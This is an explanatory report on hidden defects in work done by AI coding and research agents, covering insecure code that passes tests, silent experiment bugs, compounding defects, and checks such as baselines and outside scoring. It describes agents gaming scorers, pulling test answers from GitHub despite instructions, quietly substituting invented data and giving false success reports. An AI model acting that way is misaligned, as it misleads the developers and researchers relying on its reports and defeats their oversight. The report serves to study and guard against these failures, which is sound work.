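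In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task called for. Often it tidied the code around a dangerous command but kept the command. One agent had to stop outsiders from running their own commands on a server. It renamed some variables and limited the length of the input, but still sent that input to the server's command line. The tests used only harmless input, so they passed. In another 52 cases the repair introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around. These incomplete defences had the highest average risk score, and they may also reassure a reviewer who sees some protection.

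In several of the systems, a second AI agent acted as reviewer but rarely flagged the problem. However, every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so writer and reviewer were probably prone to missing the same flaws. The 170 cases also don't give a failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find varied examples and their automated checks would have missed some flaws.

A more capable agent can make the same kind of mistake after testing its work thoroughly. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked the model Kimi K3 to rebuild part of a program that imports uploaded files. The model wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug with damaged files. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because a malicious upload could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing. A developer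 could have read a truthful report that the import worked and all 33 checks passed, and wrongly taken it as evidence that the code was safe.

### Whether newer models write safer code

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families across three generations of each. The models completed 119 short programming tasks in which security mattered but the instructions did not mention it. The researchers ran each answer against functional tests and a simulated attack. In every family, the newest generation wrote working and secure code more often than the first.

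They also measured how often code worked but was insecure. Among the newest flagship models, this ranged from 13% of all answers for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's figure had barely fallen from about 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro two years earlier, but the share of answers that worked had risen from 69% to 94%. For a developer who knows only that the code passes its functional tests, the chance that it is vulnerable therefore fell from about 45% (31 ÷ 69) to 30% (28 ÷ 94), which is an improvement but still a high risk on tasks like these.

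Upgrading a model can also bring back old security flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs a user's text as a program, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started doing it again. OpenAI's newest models were more likely than GPT-4o to write code that reads memory outside the allowed range. A team that stops checking for a type of flaw because its current model avoids it may miss that flaw in code written by the next release.

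Agents have more trouble with larger jobs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real projects, each of which a human programmer had once written with a vulnerability. The best agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the features and code that was also secure for 11.8%, a gap of 45 percentage points. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tested the strongest models of October 2026 on SusVibes and found gaps of 38 to 44 points. Security may have improved even though the gap has hardly narrowed, because both rates can rise together. On other tests in the same study, stronger models wrote safer code without being asked.

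Wu, Ge and colleagues gave six leading models 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code both worked and was secure in only 25.1% of tasks. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult cases, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary agent code is vulnerable.

The models did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were working and secure. A careful programmer checks the size of a piece of data without being told to. The figure fell to 18.3% for access control, which includes flaws like the one in the shop's order page, and to 0.7% for withholding private information. These protections depend on rules that the instructions never stated. Some are easy to guess, such as the rule that Ben shouldn't be able to read Ana's orders. Others may be impossible to guess,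 in which case the low scores partly reflect missing information rather than poor programming.

The researchers then added one sentence asking for secure code and ran four of the models again. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1. The reminder takes almost no effort, so it is worth including, but most of the code remained insecure or didn't work, and the models still did very badly at withholding private information. The shop's developer would probably do better to state the rule that customers may open only their own orders, and to ask for a test in which someone tries to open another customer's order.

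## Silent bugs in machine learning experiments run by agents

A machine learning experiment produces a number, such as the share of test questions a new model answers correctly, and it usually still produces one when it has a serious bug. The researcher who asked an agent to run the experiment then gets a success report with a plausible score. Often there are no customers or attackers who might eventually expose the bug.

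In a typical experiment, a program trains a model on one set of examples, compares versions of it on a second (the validation set) and measures the chosen version on a third (the test set). A bug at any step can change the final number without stopping the program. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents SilentTrain Bench, a set of repair tasks built around such bugs. In one, a full pass through the training data finishes without processing any of it. In another, the program leaves part of the model's error out of the total it reports. The software libraries that many experiments share can also contain silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts these library bugs into nine categories and concludes that no universal check could catch them all.

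People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose a team tries 200 ideas, of which 20 work, and a silent bug affects one experiment in ten. On average, 18 of the 20 bugs fall on ideas that don't work. If half of those 18 bugs raise the score enough to make a useless idea look successful, the team gets nine false successes. Because the team investigates disappointing results, it fixes any bug that made a good idea look bad, so all 20 good ideas look successful too. Nine of the 29 apparent successes, or 31%, are then false, although only 10% of the experiments had a bug.

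Even a correct conclusion doesn't prove that the experiment worked. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) gave agents 461 research tasks taken from 51 published AI papers. The top-ranked agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 21.0% for correct conclusions but only 2.9% for code that was both appropriate and able to run. It got everything right in 0.5% of tasks. Some of its correct conclusions were probably guesses. o3-mini is old by late 2026, but someone who reads only an agent's conclusion still can't tell whether a working experiment supports it.

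### A perfect score from mismatched labels

A bug that Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe produced the best score possible. AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta, which its developers tested on past Kaggle competitions (public data science contests). The bug came from an agent working on a contest to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. With shorter variable names, the faulty code was:

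```python
outcomes = ["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]
answers = train_df[outcomes].idxmax(axis=1).values
loss = log_loss(answers[val_idx], val_pred, labels=[0, 1, 2])
```

The second line finds the correct outcome for each example. The agent's comment gave the results as 0, 1 and 2, but `idxmax` returns a column name, such as the text "winner_model_b". The third line sets the scoring function's expected values to the numbers 0, 1 and 2.

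The function is meant to calculate log loss, an error measure where lower is better. Log loss is the average, over all examples, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. A model that gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third scores 1.10, and a score of 0 requires complete certainty in every right answer. Because none of the text labels matched a number, there was nothing to add up, and the function returned 0.0 whatever the model predicted. Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrated this with three arbitrary predictions that each gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.3. The function returned 0.0, although the true loss was 1.20, worse than guessing evenly.

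A person would probably find a perfect score suspicious, but the agent was part of an automated search that generates many candidate programs and keeps the best, so the search ranked this one first. No correct program could replace it, and any later candidate built on it could inherit the bug. If one candidate in 100 has a bug like this, a search through 100 candidates has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of selecting a buggy program, and longer searches raise that chance. A bug that lowered the loss from 1.00 to 0.95 would be just as wrong and much harder to notice.

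AIRA2 addresses this by taking scoring away from the agent. Its developers divide the labelled examples once, before the search begins. The agent sees the answers to 80% of them. The system scores each candidate on another 10%, in a separate container, and shows the agent only the score. It uses the last 10% to choose the final entry. An agent can still confuse text with numbers in its own code, but that bug can no longer produce a perfect score.

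On 30 competitions, AIRA2 ranked on average at the 76th percentile of the contest leaderboards after 72 hours. When agents scored themselves instead, it ranked at the 56th and had stopped improving after the first day. The self-scoring agents also chose their own validation examples, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to lucky choices that made weak programs look good. Buggy scoring code is only part of the reason, so the comparison supports outside scoring but doesn't show how common bugs like the label mismatch are.

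Hiding the answers also gives little protection if the agent can find them elsewhere. On a second set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. The developers read all the solution code and found problems with five of those 11. For a task on financial questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table from them. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. In a less blatant case, the agent chose a model whose original training data probably included the test problems.

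### Data changes missing from the paper

Some agent systems write the research paper as well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, to be accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule such as "the number of squares is even".

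Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems would peek at them. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test labels. In 20 runs of each system, the researchers found no peeking, but they did find data that didn't belong in the experiments.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%. Its code had used only a subset of the data, which could easily add a point by luck. On a subset of 500 examples, for instance, chance typically moves a score of 70% by about two points. In another run, Agent Laboratory invented a dataset and scored 66%, which was below the ceiling and so raised no suspicion. Neither run's paper disclosed the change to the data.

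In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the data or invented data, which its papers sometimes did not mention. It reported 100% accuracy in three of those runs. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory made its changes to speed up training or prototyping. Programmers also use smaller or made-up datasets to check quickly whether their code runs. This becomes misleading when nobody switches back to the original data and the paper still describes the experiment the user requested.

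Test scores also influenced which experiment each system reported. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and recorded which one it picked as the best. Then they reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and had each system pick again.

| | Picked the best on training and validation | Picked the worst on training and validation |
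|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49% |

Choosing the method with the best test score inflates the reported result even if the code is correct. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that are all no better than a coin toss and tests each on 100 examples. Each will score 50% on average, give or take about five points, but the best of the 20 will score around 59%. With 10,000 test examples, the best would score about 51%. The inflation shrinks as the test set grows and increases with the number of methods tried. A paper that reports the best score may not mention the other 19 methods or how the agent chose among them.

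The two systems ran on 2025 models, and current agents may disclose more. The selection problem comes from how the developers designed the systems, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

### Success reports without evidence

Requiring an agent to produce its records is a more basic safeguard. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested agents on eight tasks, such as loading a dataset or training a small image model. A system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was only prompted to reflect on and criticise its own work claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of them.

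That result is less damning than it looks because the system didn't have to log its work, and a task without a record counts as unverified whether or not the agent did it. When Chen required records and checked them after each run, two of the eight tasks still failed. A second check, which examined the success criteria before any code ran, blocked one badly specified task, and the other seven passed.

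EviBound's final step checks whether a run with the stated identifier exists, finished and produced the required files. It can also check whether a score falls within a set range. This catches an agent that reports 94% accuracy without training anything. It wouldn't catch the label mismatch, because that run finished and saved a real score. Chen's sample criteria allow any validation loss from 0 to 5, so even the impossible 0.0 would pass.

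A results table can mislead even when every score in it is properly recorded. Suppose a standard method scores 72% on each of two tasks. An agent's new method scores 80% and 60% with one setting, and 60% and 80% with another. Both settings average 70%, which is worse than the standard method. If the agent reports the better score for each task, its table shows the new method beating the standard one with 80% on both tasks, although neither setting achieved that.

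This risk exists wherever an agent fills in a table one score at a time. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents tried to improve on the standard methods from five recent papers. Each agent received a results table with blanks for its own method, and could run the grading script on one part of the task at a time. The script can confirm each score, but readers also need to know the settings that produced the scores to tell whether they belong together.

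An agent running on GPT-5 beat the supplied methods in only one of 15 attempts and completed about a quarter of the parts. Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its failings. They also had a second agent check the logs and file changes for signs of cheating, such as edits to the grading code or suspiciously perfect scores. They developed this second agent by planting known cheats and refining its instructions, which is a sensible way to test it before relying on it.

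### Using AI to audit the records

An auditor needs to see a project's logs and code as well as the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked an AI model to judge whether research projects contained one of four faults, including leaked test data and selection by test score, which half of them did. With only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it raised a false alarm on 30% of sound projects. A researcher who has only the agent's report is in much the same position as the model with only the paper.

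How well an agent organises its records also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compared the team's own research agent with two others, Kosmos and a coding agent running in a loop, on a project to classify variable stars. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They gave AI auditors the report and the system's records, and repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

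They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of altered claims an auditor flags with the share of its flags that are correct. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest auditing model, scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and lower with the other two systems' records. Without any records, it scored between 0.135 and 0.315, because most of the altered claims looked reasonable.

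The looping coding agent's original report had warned that it used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Queen and colleagues removed the warning, and all three auditors that received this version missed the change. The evidence was still in the records, scattered across separate experiments. A missing warning is harder to catch than a false number because the report contains no claim to check against the records. In Kosmos's records, only three of six auditors noticed that a coverage figure had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary only pointed to another file that held the true value.

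Queen and colleagues built both DiscoveryAgent and the test, which checked only whether reports matched records. If a program prints 0.0 and the report gives 0.0, the two match. To find the label mismatch, an auditor would have to examine the code that produced the record.

Finding faults in code is harder, even for an agent that knows they exist. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in 22 working machine learning projects and asked agents to repair them without a description of the faults. The best of 14 models repaired 95% of the projects in the easiest tier, which had one bug each, and 9% in the hardest, which had 50 or more. Few real projects resemble the hardest tier, so the first figure is more relevant to a short experiment. That figure is encouraging, but a researcher whose experiment gave a favorable result may never ask an agent to look for bugs and repair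 them.

### What agents' notes reveal

Agents sometimes disclose a problem in notes that nobody reads. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) ran research agents on 14 problems and found four cases in which they exploited a weakness in the scoring. In two of these cases, the agents had described the exploit before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

One of those two tasks was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the network's five parameters into ordinary program code, where the scoring program didn't count them, so the counted total fell from five to one. The agent listed this in its final message as a risk for reviewers. The other task was to find planets in telescope data. An agent wrote in its notebook that certain kinds of claim earned unlimited extra credit, then submitted 279 of them.

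Ganesan concludes that "reading the notebooks is a cheap detector", and asking an agent what a sceptical reviewer would object to also takes almost no effort. But two of the four exploits didn't come to light this way, and notes can reveal only problems the agent recognised. In the chatbot contest, the agent's comment gave the wrong type of label and would have misled a reader who trusted it.

Ganesan also describes a scoring error that got past every automated check. An agent set up a task to find a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts 31 inputs in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record is 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so the score for a network with *n* comparisons was

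(*n* − 175) ÷ (186 − 175).

A poor network with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364. An auditing agent read the formula as its author had intended and approved it. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores disagreed but did not identify the cause. The error did no harm because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have ranked it below worse networks and left the discovery out of the report.

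### How often people catch these errors

Queen and colleagues also measured how well people find errors in agent-run research. They generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's projects on protein mutations, inserted false statements about the results and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find mistakes.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full records and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
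| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Three of the first group's four reviewers must have found none of the inserted errors, which is a poor result. However, some of those errors may have contradicted only the logs, which that group didn't have. Its other 20 findings weren't necessarily wrong, because the paper could have had faults that nobody planted. The second group had both an audit agent and more evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent helped. With only four people in each group, the percentages could change a lot if the study were repeated.

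This experiment tested false statements in a paper, so it can't show how often people notice a bug in the code behind a result. The other evidence is individual cases in which someone caught the bug. AIRA2's developers found the lookup table by reading code, but nobody knows what else they missed. Ganesan made the same reversed-score mistake on a chip design task and spotted it before any agent started work. In both cases, someone chose to look closely before trusting the scores.

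People and audit agents can also follow up a suspicion together. An audit agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's protein predictions to test data that the system had downloaded despite instructions not to, and identified the round of research in which this had happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to the end of the previous round, blocked the relevant web addresses and ran the rest again. They could do this only because the system had saved its state after every step.

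### Checks for agent-run experiments

A researcher can test an experiment without reading all its code, by running it on inputs whose correct result is known. The table shows which errors four such checks would expose.

| Error | Baseline with a known score | Shuffled labels | Scoring by someone else | Rerun from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels don't match the scoring function | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
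| Agent used a subset of the data | Sometimes | No | Yes | Only with the full data |
| Agent invented the data | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Only with the real data |
| Agent picked the best test score | No | If the whole search is repeated | Yes, with unused test data | No |
| Agent downloaded the answers | No | No | No, if the answers are public | Yes, without internet access |
| Score runs backwards | Yes | Usually | No, if the scorer has the error | No |

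The first check is to score something simple whose result anyone can calculate. For the chatbot contest, a model that always guesses evenly must have a log loss of 1.10:

```python
import numpy as np

even_guess = np.full((len(val_idx), 3), 1/3)
print(log_loss(answers[val_idx], even_guess, labels=[0, 1, 2]))
```

With the agent's labels, this prints 0.0, so the researcher knows at once that the scoring is broken. The check takes a few seconds, so it is worth running on every experiment. A second baseline should be an established method with a published score. If it does much better than that score, the data may be too easy, as the invented datasets were for The AI Scientist v2. After the sorting network error, Ganesan also recommends comparing a good solution with a bad one to check that the good one scores better.

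A researcher can check for bugs by shuffling the labels, or correct answers, in the original dataset before any other step, then running the whole experiment again. Shuffling breaks any real connection between the examples and their answers, so accuracy should fall to about 50% if there are two equally common answers. If it stays high, the experiment is faulty. The program may be ignoring the supplied data, scoring incorrectly or using test answers to prepare its inputs. This requires another round of training, but a small model is often enough. The check won't expose an agent that downloaded the real answers, because these no longer match the shuffled ones and the score falls as it would in a sound experiment.

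When someone else does the scoring, a person or a separate program holds the test answers and the agent submits only predictions, so it can't choose an easier subset or break the scoring code. The researcher should also limit how many times the agent sees a score, since 20 attempts on the same test set can make a lucky result look like an improvement. For public datasets, the agent needs a computer without internet access, or the researcher needs test examples that have never been online. The scorer itself needs the baseline check, because an error there affects every result.

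A rerun from scratch uses a clean computer, a fresh copy of the data and a new random seed (the number that sets the program's random choices). It exposes results that depend on a leftover file, a manual edit or one lucky run, but not errors in the code, which will produce the same wrong answer again. Asking the agent to rewrite the experiment may not help much. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when a coding agent misunderstood a software problem, its wrong fixes were nearly identical across five attempts. Different models often failed on the same problems too, though some problems misled only one model. A person who writes the scoring code from the original question, without seeing the agent's version, provides better evidence than several matching reruns.

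Outsiders often can't rerun an experiment properly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The researcher who launched the agent is therefore usually best placed to repeat the work, and should arrange to save those records before the agent starts. A full rerun can double the cost of an experiment, so it makes most sense for results that will decide what the team does next, including results so good that checking them seems unnecessary.

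## How hidden defects build up over long delegation

In most software projects, each new task starts from the code the last one left, including any defects nobody noticed. How far those defects spread depends partly on delegation length, the amount of work an agent does between human checks.

### More finished work per person

Direct measurements of delegation length are scarce, but Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how much finished work one developer produces in a day. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up each contributor's hours per day.

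| Quarter | Contributor-days | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025 Q3 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025 Q4 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026 Q1 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026 Q2 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about 8% of contributor-days contained at least as much work as an engineer could do by hand in 24 hours without sleep. The share was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, which is a better starting point than the previous quarter's 2.0% because that figure comes from only two such days.

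These estimates are rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest on a typical pull request. They also don't measure how often anyone checked the work. A contributor could produce 24 hours of work through ten small tasks and read every result. But a person with an eight-hour day can't check 24 hours of work as carefully as eight, so either each check covers more work or some of the work goes unchecked.

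Agents can also handle longer tasks than before. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that it has recently grown tenfold a year, or doubled in under four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, but warns that the estimate is noisy because METR has few tasks that long. A developer who delegates a task at this horizon should expect the agent to fail half the time.

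Repeated failures can make a run long even when the task isn't demanding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that they can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### Three ways defects could multiply

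An agent can write sound new code on top of faulty old code. Suppose the shop whose discount function wrongly discounts single items asks for free delivery on orders of at least $55 after the discount:

```python
def delivery_fee(prices):
    """Free delivery on orders of $55 or more, after discount."""
    return 0 if order_total(prices) >= 55 else 5

def test_free_delivery():
    assert delivery_fee([30, 30]) == 0
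```

Two $30 lamps should cost $54, which is below the free-delivery threshold, but `order_total` returns $60, so the shop now also wrongly gives free delivery. The test also makes the first defect harder to remove. If someone corrects the discount, `test_free_delivery` fails, and an agent told to get the tests passing might restore the defect.

An agent can also take an earlier success report as fact. Long jobs often span several sessions, and an agent starting a new session may know about earlier work only from progress notes and summaries. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request didn't contain the work. An agent that read "Done" in a later session would have had little reason to check the pull request.

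Coding agents seem more trustworthy when they admit failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating an agent's report only as a sign that an attempt is ready to check, and marking work complete only on independent evidence.

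Longer delegation also means that each human check must cover more work. A reviewer who finds a fault after ten changes may have to work out which change introduced it and whether later changes depend on it.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are invented. Suppose each step of an agent's work adds *p* new defects on average, plus *a* more for every defect already in the code. Testing and review catch some of the new ones, and a share *e*, the escape share, gets through. Code with *D* defects before a step then has

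*D* + *e* × (*p* + *a* × *D*)

defects after it. Starting from clean code, the total after *n* steps is

*D* = (*p* ÷ *a*) × [(1 + *ae*)ⁿ − 1].

With *p* = 0.1, *a* = 0.05 and 50 steps, the code ends up with about 12.2 hidden defects if 80% of new defects escape review, compared with 4 if old defects never led to new ones. If only 30% escape, it ends up with about 2.2, compared with 1.5. Better review therefore prevents both the defects it catches and the further defects they would have caused.

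Developers and agents also fix old defects. Suppose they repair a share *q* of the existing defects at each step. If *q* is greater than *ae*, the total levels off at *pe* ÷ (*q* − *ae*). If *q* is smaller, the total keeps growing at an increasing rate. The table gives the number of defects after 50 steps.

| Old defects repaired at each step | 80% of new defects escape | 30% of new defects escape |
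|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.3 |

With these numbers, repairing 10% of old defects at each step helps more than cutting the escape share from 80% to 30%. A team that reviews every change but never returns to old code could therefore be worse off than one with weaker review and steady repairs.

The model treats all defects alike, although an unused variable is unlikely to cause new faults and a wrong price rule may cause many. It also keeps *e* constant, but a reviewer with more to read will probably miss a larger share of the defects.

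### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) came close to testing this model. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but nobody told the agent the results.

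The ten models, all from 2026, completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A chain counted as complete only if every hidden test passed at the end.

Most of this drop can be explained without compounding. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would get through all 20 without a failure only 36% of the time. The agents did so 39% of the time, and completed more chains than that because they sometimes repaired a failure before the end. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that long tasks are harder partly because they contain more work, so a declining success rate is "evidence about deployment, not about mechanism". The same caution applies to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), where scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% in continuous development.

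What happened after a failure is better evidence. Cuadron and Gupta took chains in which an agent had reported a failed request as complete, and recorded how often later requests failed their own tests:

| Unrepaired failures in the code | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| One | 12.7% | 16.2% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Two | 36.1% | 29.5% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
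| Three | 33.7% | 40.0% | 43.8% | 48.6% |
| Four | 66.1% | 74.1% | 57.3% | 80.1% |
| Five or more | 92.5% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 90.0% |

Hard projects produce more failures at every stage, so the table exaggerates the effect of earlier failures on later ones. To allow for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same next request on the human developers' correct code. The failure rate was 9 percentage points lower for Fable 5, 15 lower for GPT-6 Astra and 19 lower for Kimi K3, although the interval for Fable 5 includes zero. Faulty code therefore seems to cause further failures, and the value of 0.05 for *a* in the mathematical model may be too low.

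A failed request isn't necessarily a new defect, however, because a single mistake about discounts in the shop could make the tests for delivery, refunds and receipts fail. Direct edits to faulty code can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because it was no smaller overall when the next request didn't change the failed request's code. Columbia DAPLab found that agents make more mistakes as the number of files grows, but that doesn't explain the gap either, since both versions of the code were at the same stage of the project.

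When the earlier work had passed every hidden test, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers'. The average difference was one percentage point, so agent-written code wasn't the problem in itself.

The experiment also gives some evidence about the effect of reusing success reports as fact. Three models continued from the same faulty code, either in the old conversation, which contained their own claim of success, or in a new one. Starting a new conversation didn't clearly help any of them, and Fable 5 failed about 4 points more often when it did so. In this setting, the faulty code seems to have caused the failures, rather than the agent's memory of having finished. The experiment didn't test written progress notes, which might mislead an agent more in a new session because it has nothing else to rely on.

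An AI judge re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures out of 4,787 and attributed 795 to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The agents' true record is therefore somewhat better than these figures.

### Agents rarely repair what they don't notice

Agents repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain. If those repairs were spread evenly over ten later requests, the repair rate would be about 1.5% to 4% per request. Nobody was checking the agents' work, so *e* was effectively 1, and even with *a* at 0.05 that rate is too low to stop defects from accumulating. The actual pattern is worse, because most repairs came within two requests and older failures usually stayed.

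*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that repairs are rare because agents are much worse at finding their errors than at fixing them. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through two to ten stages, and the agent keeps the same conversation throughout. Ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but had the whole feature working at the end only 28.5% of the time. After a failed stage, they never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it.

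The agents' own tests did little to reveal hidden defects. Among the stages that followed a failed stage, 713 ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 24.5% of these also passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. When the final test run failed, the agent usually said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. It had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of 321 cases.

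Agents passed the next stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. This 47.6-point gap is much larger than the 9 to 19 points that Cuadron and Gupta found, partly because weaker agents are more likely to fail both stages. The stages of a feature also depend closely on each other, so one defect can cause several to fail.

The two experiments found very different rates of regressions, in which an agent breaks something that already worked. Wang and colleagues found that later edits broke the project's existing behaviour in only 3.3% of the runs whose new feature worked. In the 20-request chains, agents broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts. Those chains were longer, but the agents' lack of memory of their earlier work may also matter. In one chain, GPT-5.6 checked the project's history for older behaviour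 it had to preserve. It saw that the latest commit had just added a feature, decided that nothing depended on that feature and redesigned it. GPT-5.6 had made that commit itself, and two of the tests for that earlier work then failed. Starting a new conversation removes false claims of success, but the agent also loses its knowledge of what it promised before.

A person can raise the repair rate without finding the bug. Cuadron and Gupta sent agents the message "verification failed" once after each failed request and gave them one chance to repair the work. Agents then fixed 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without the message, and the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on correct code. But with the extra round, the share of chains in which agents broke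 working tests rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

A second AI agent may not supply that message reliably. When the same ten models reviewed finished work, the lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of wrong solutions, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones.

Newer models complete more of the chains. Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) completed 39.2%, Opus 5 (July) 61.6%, and Opus 5.5 (September) 66.7%. OpenAI's models improved less, from 45.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the gain comes from making fewer first mistakes, which lowers *p*. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that once a mistake is in the code, it still hurts stronger models about as much as weaker ones.

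### Whether the code becomes harder to extend

Defects could also multiply because each change, even one that works, leaves the code in a worse state for the next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents build 36 programs from scratch and extend them over three to eight stages. The instructions described only what each program should do, so the agents had to choose the design themselves and build on it in later stages.

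One measure, "erosion", is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is roughly one plus the number of branching decisions. Functions with a complexity above 10 count as highly complex. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which weighs 120, and four with a complexity of 3 and 25 lines, which weigh 15 each. Its erosion is 120 ÷ 180, or 67%.

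Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding the same pair of branches for each new option, without moving the repeated code into its own function.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because a stage that adds a whole feature to a young program changes more than a typical commit to a mature one. But the agents' programs also stopped working as they grew. None of the 15 models passed every test for any problem from start to finish, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

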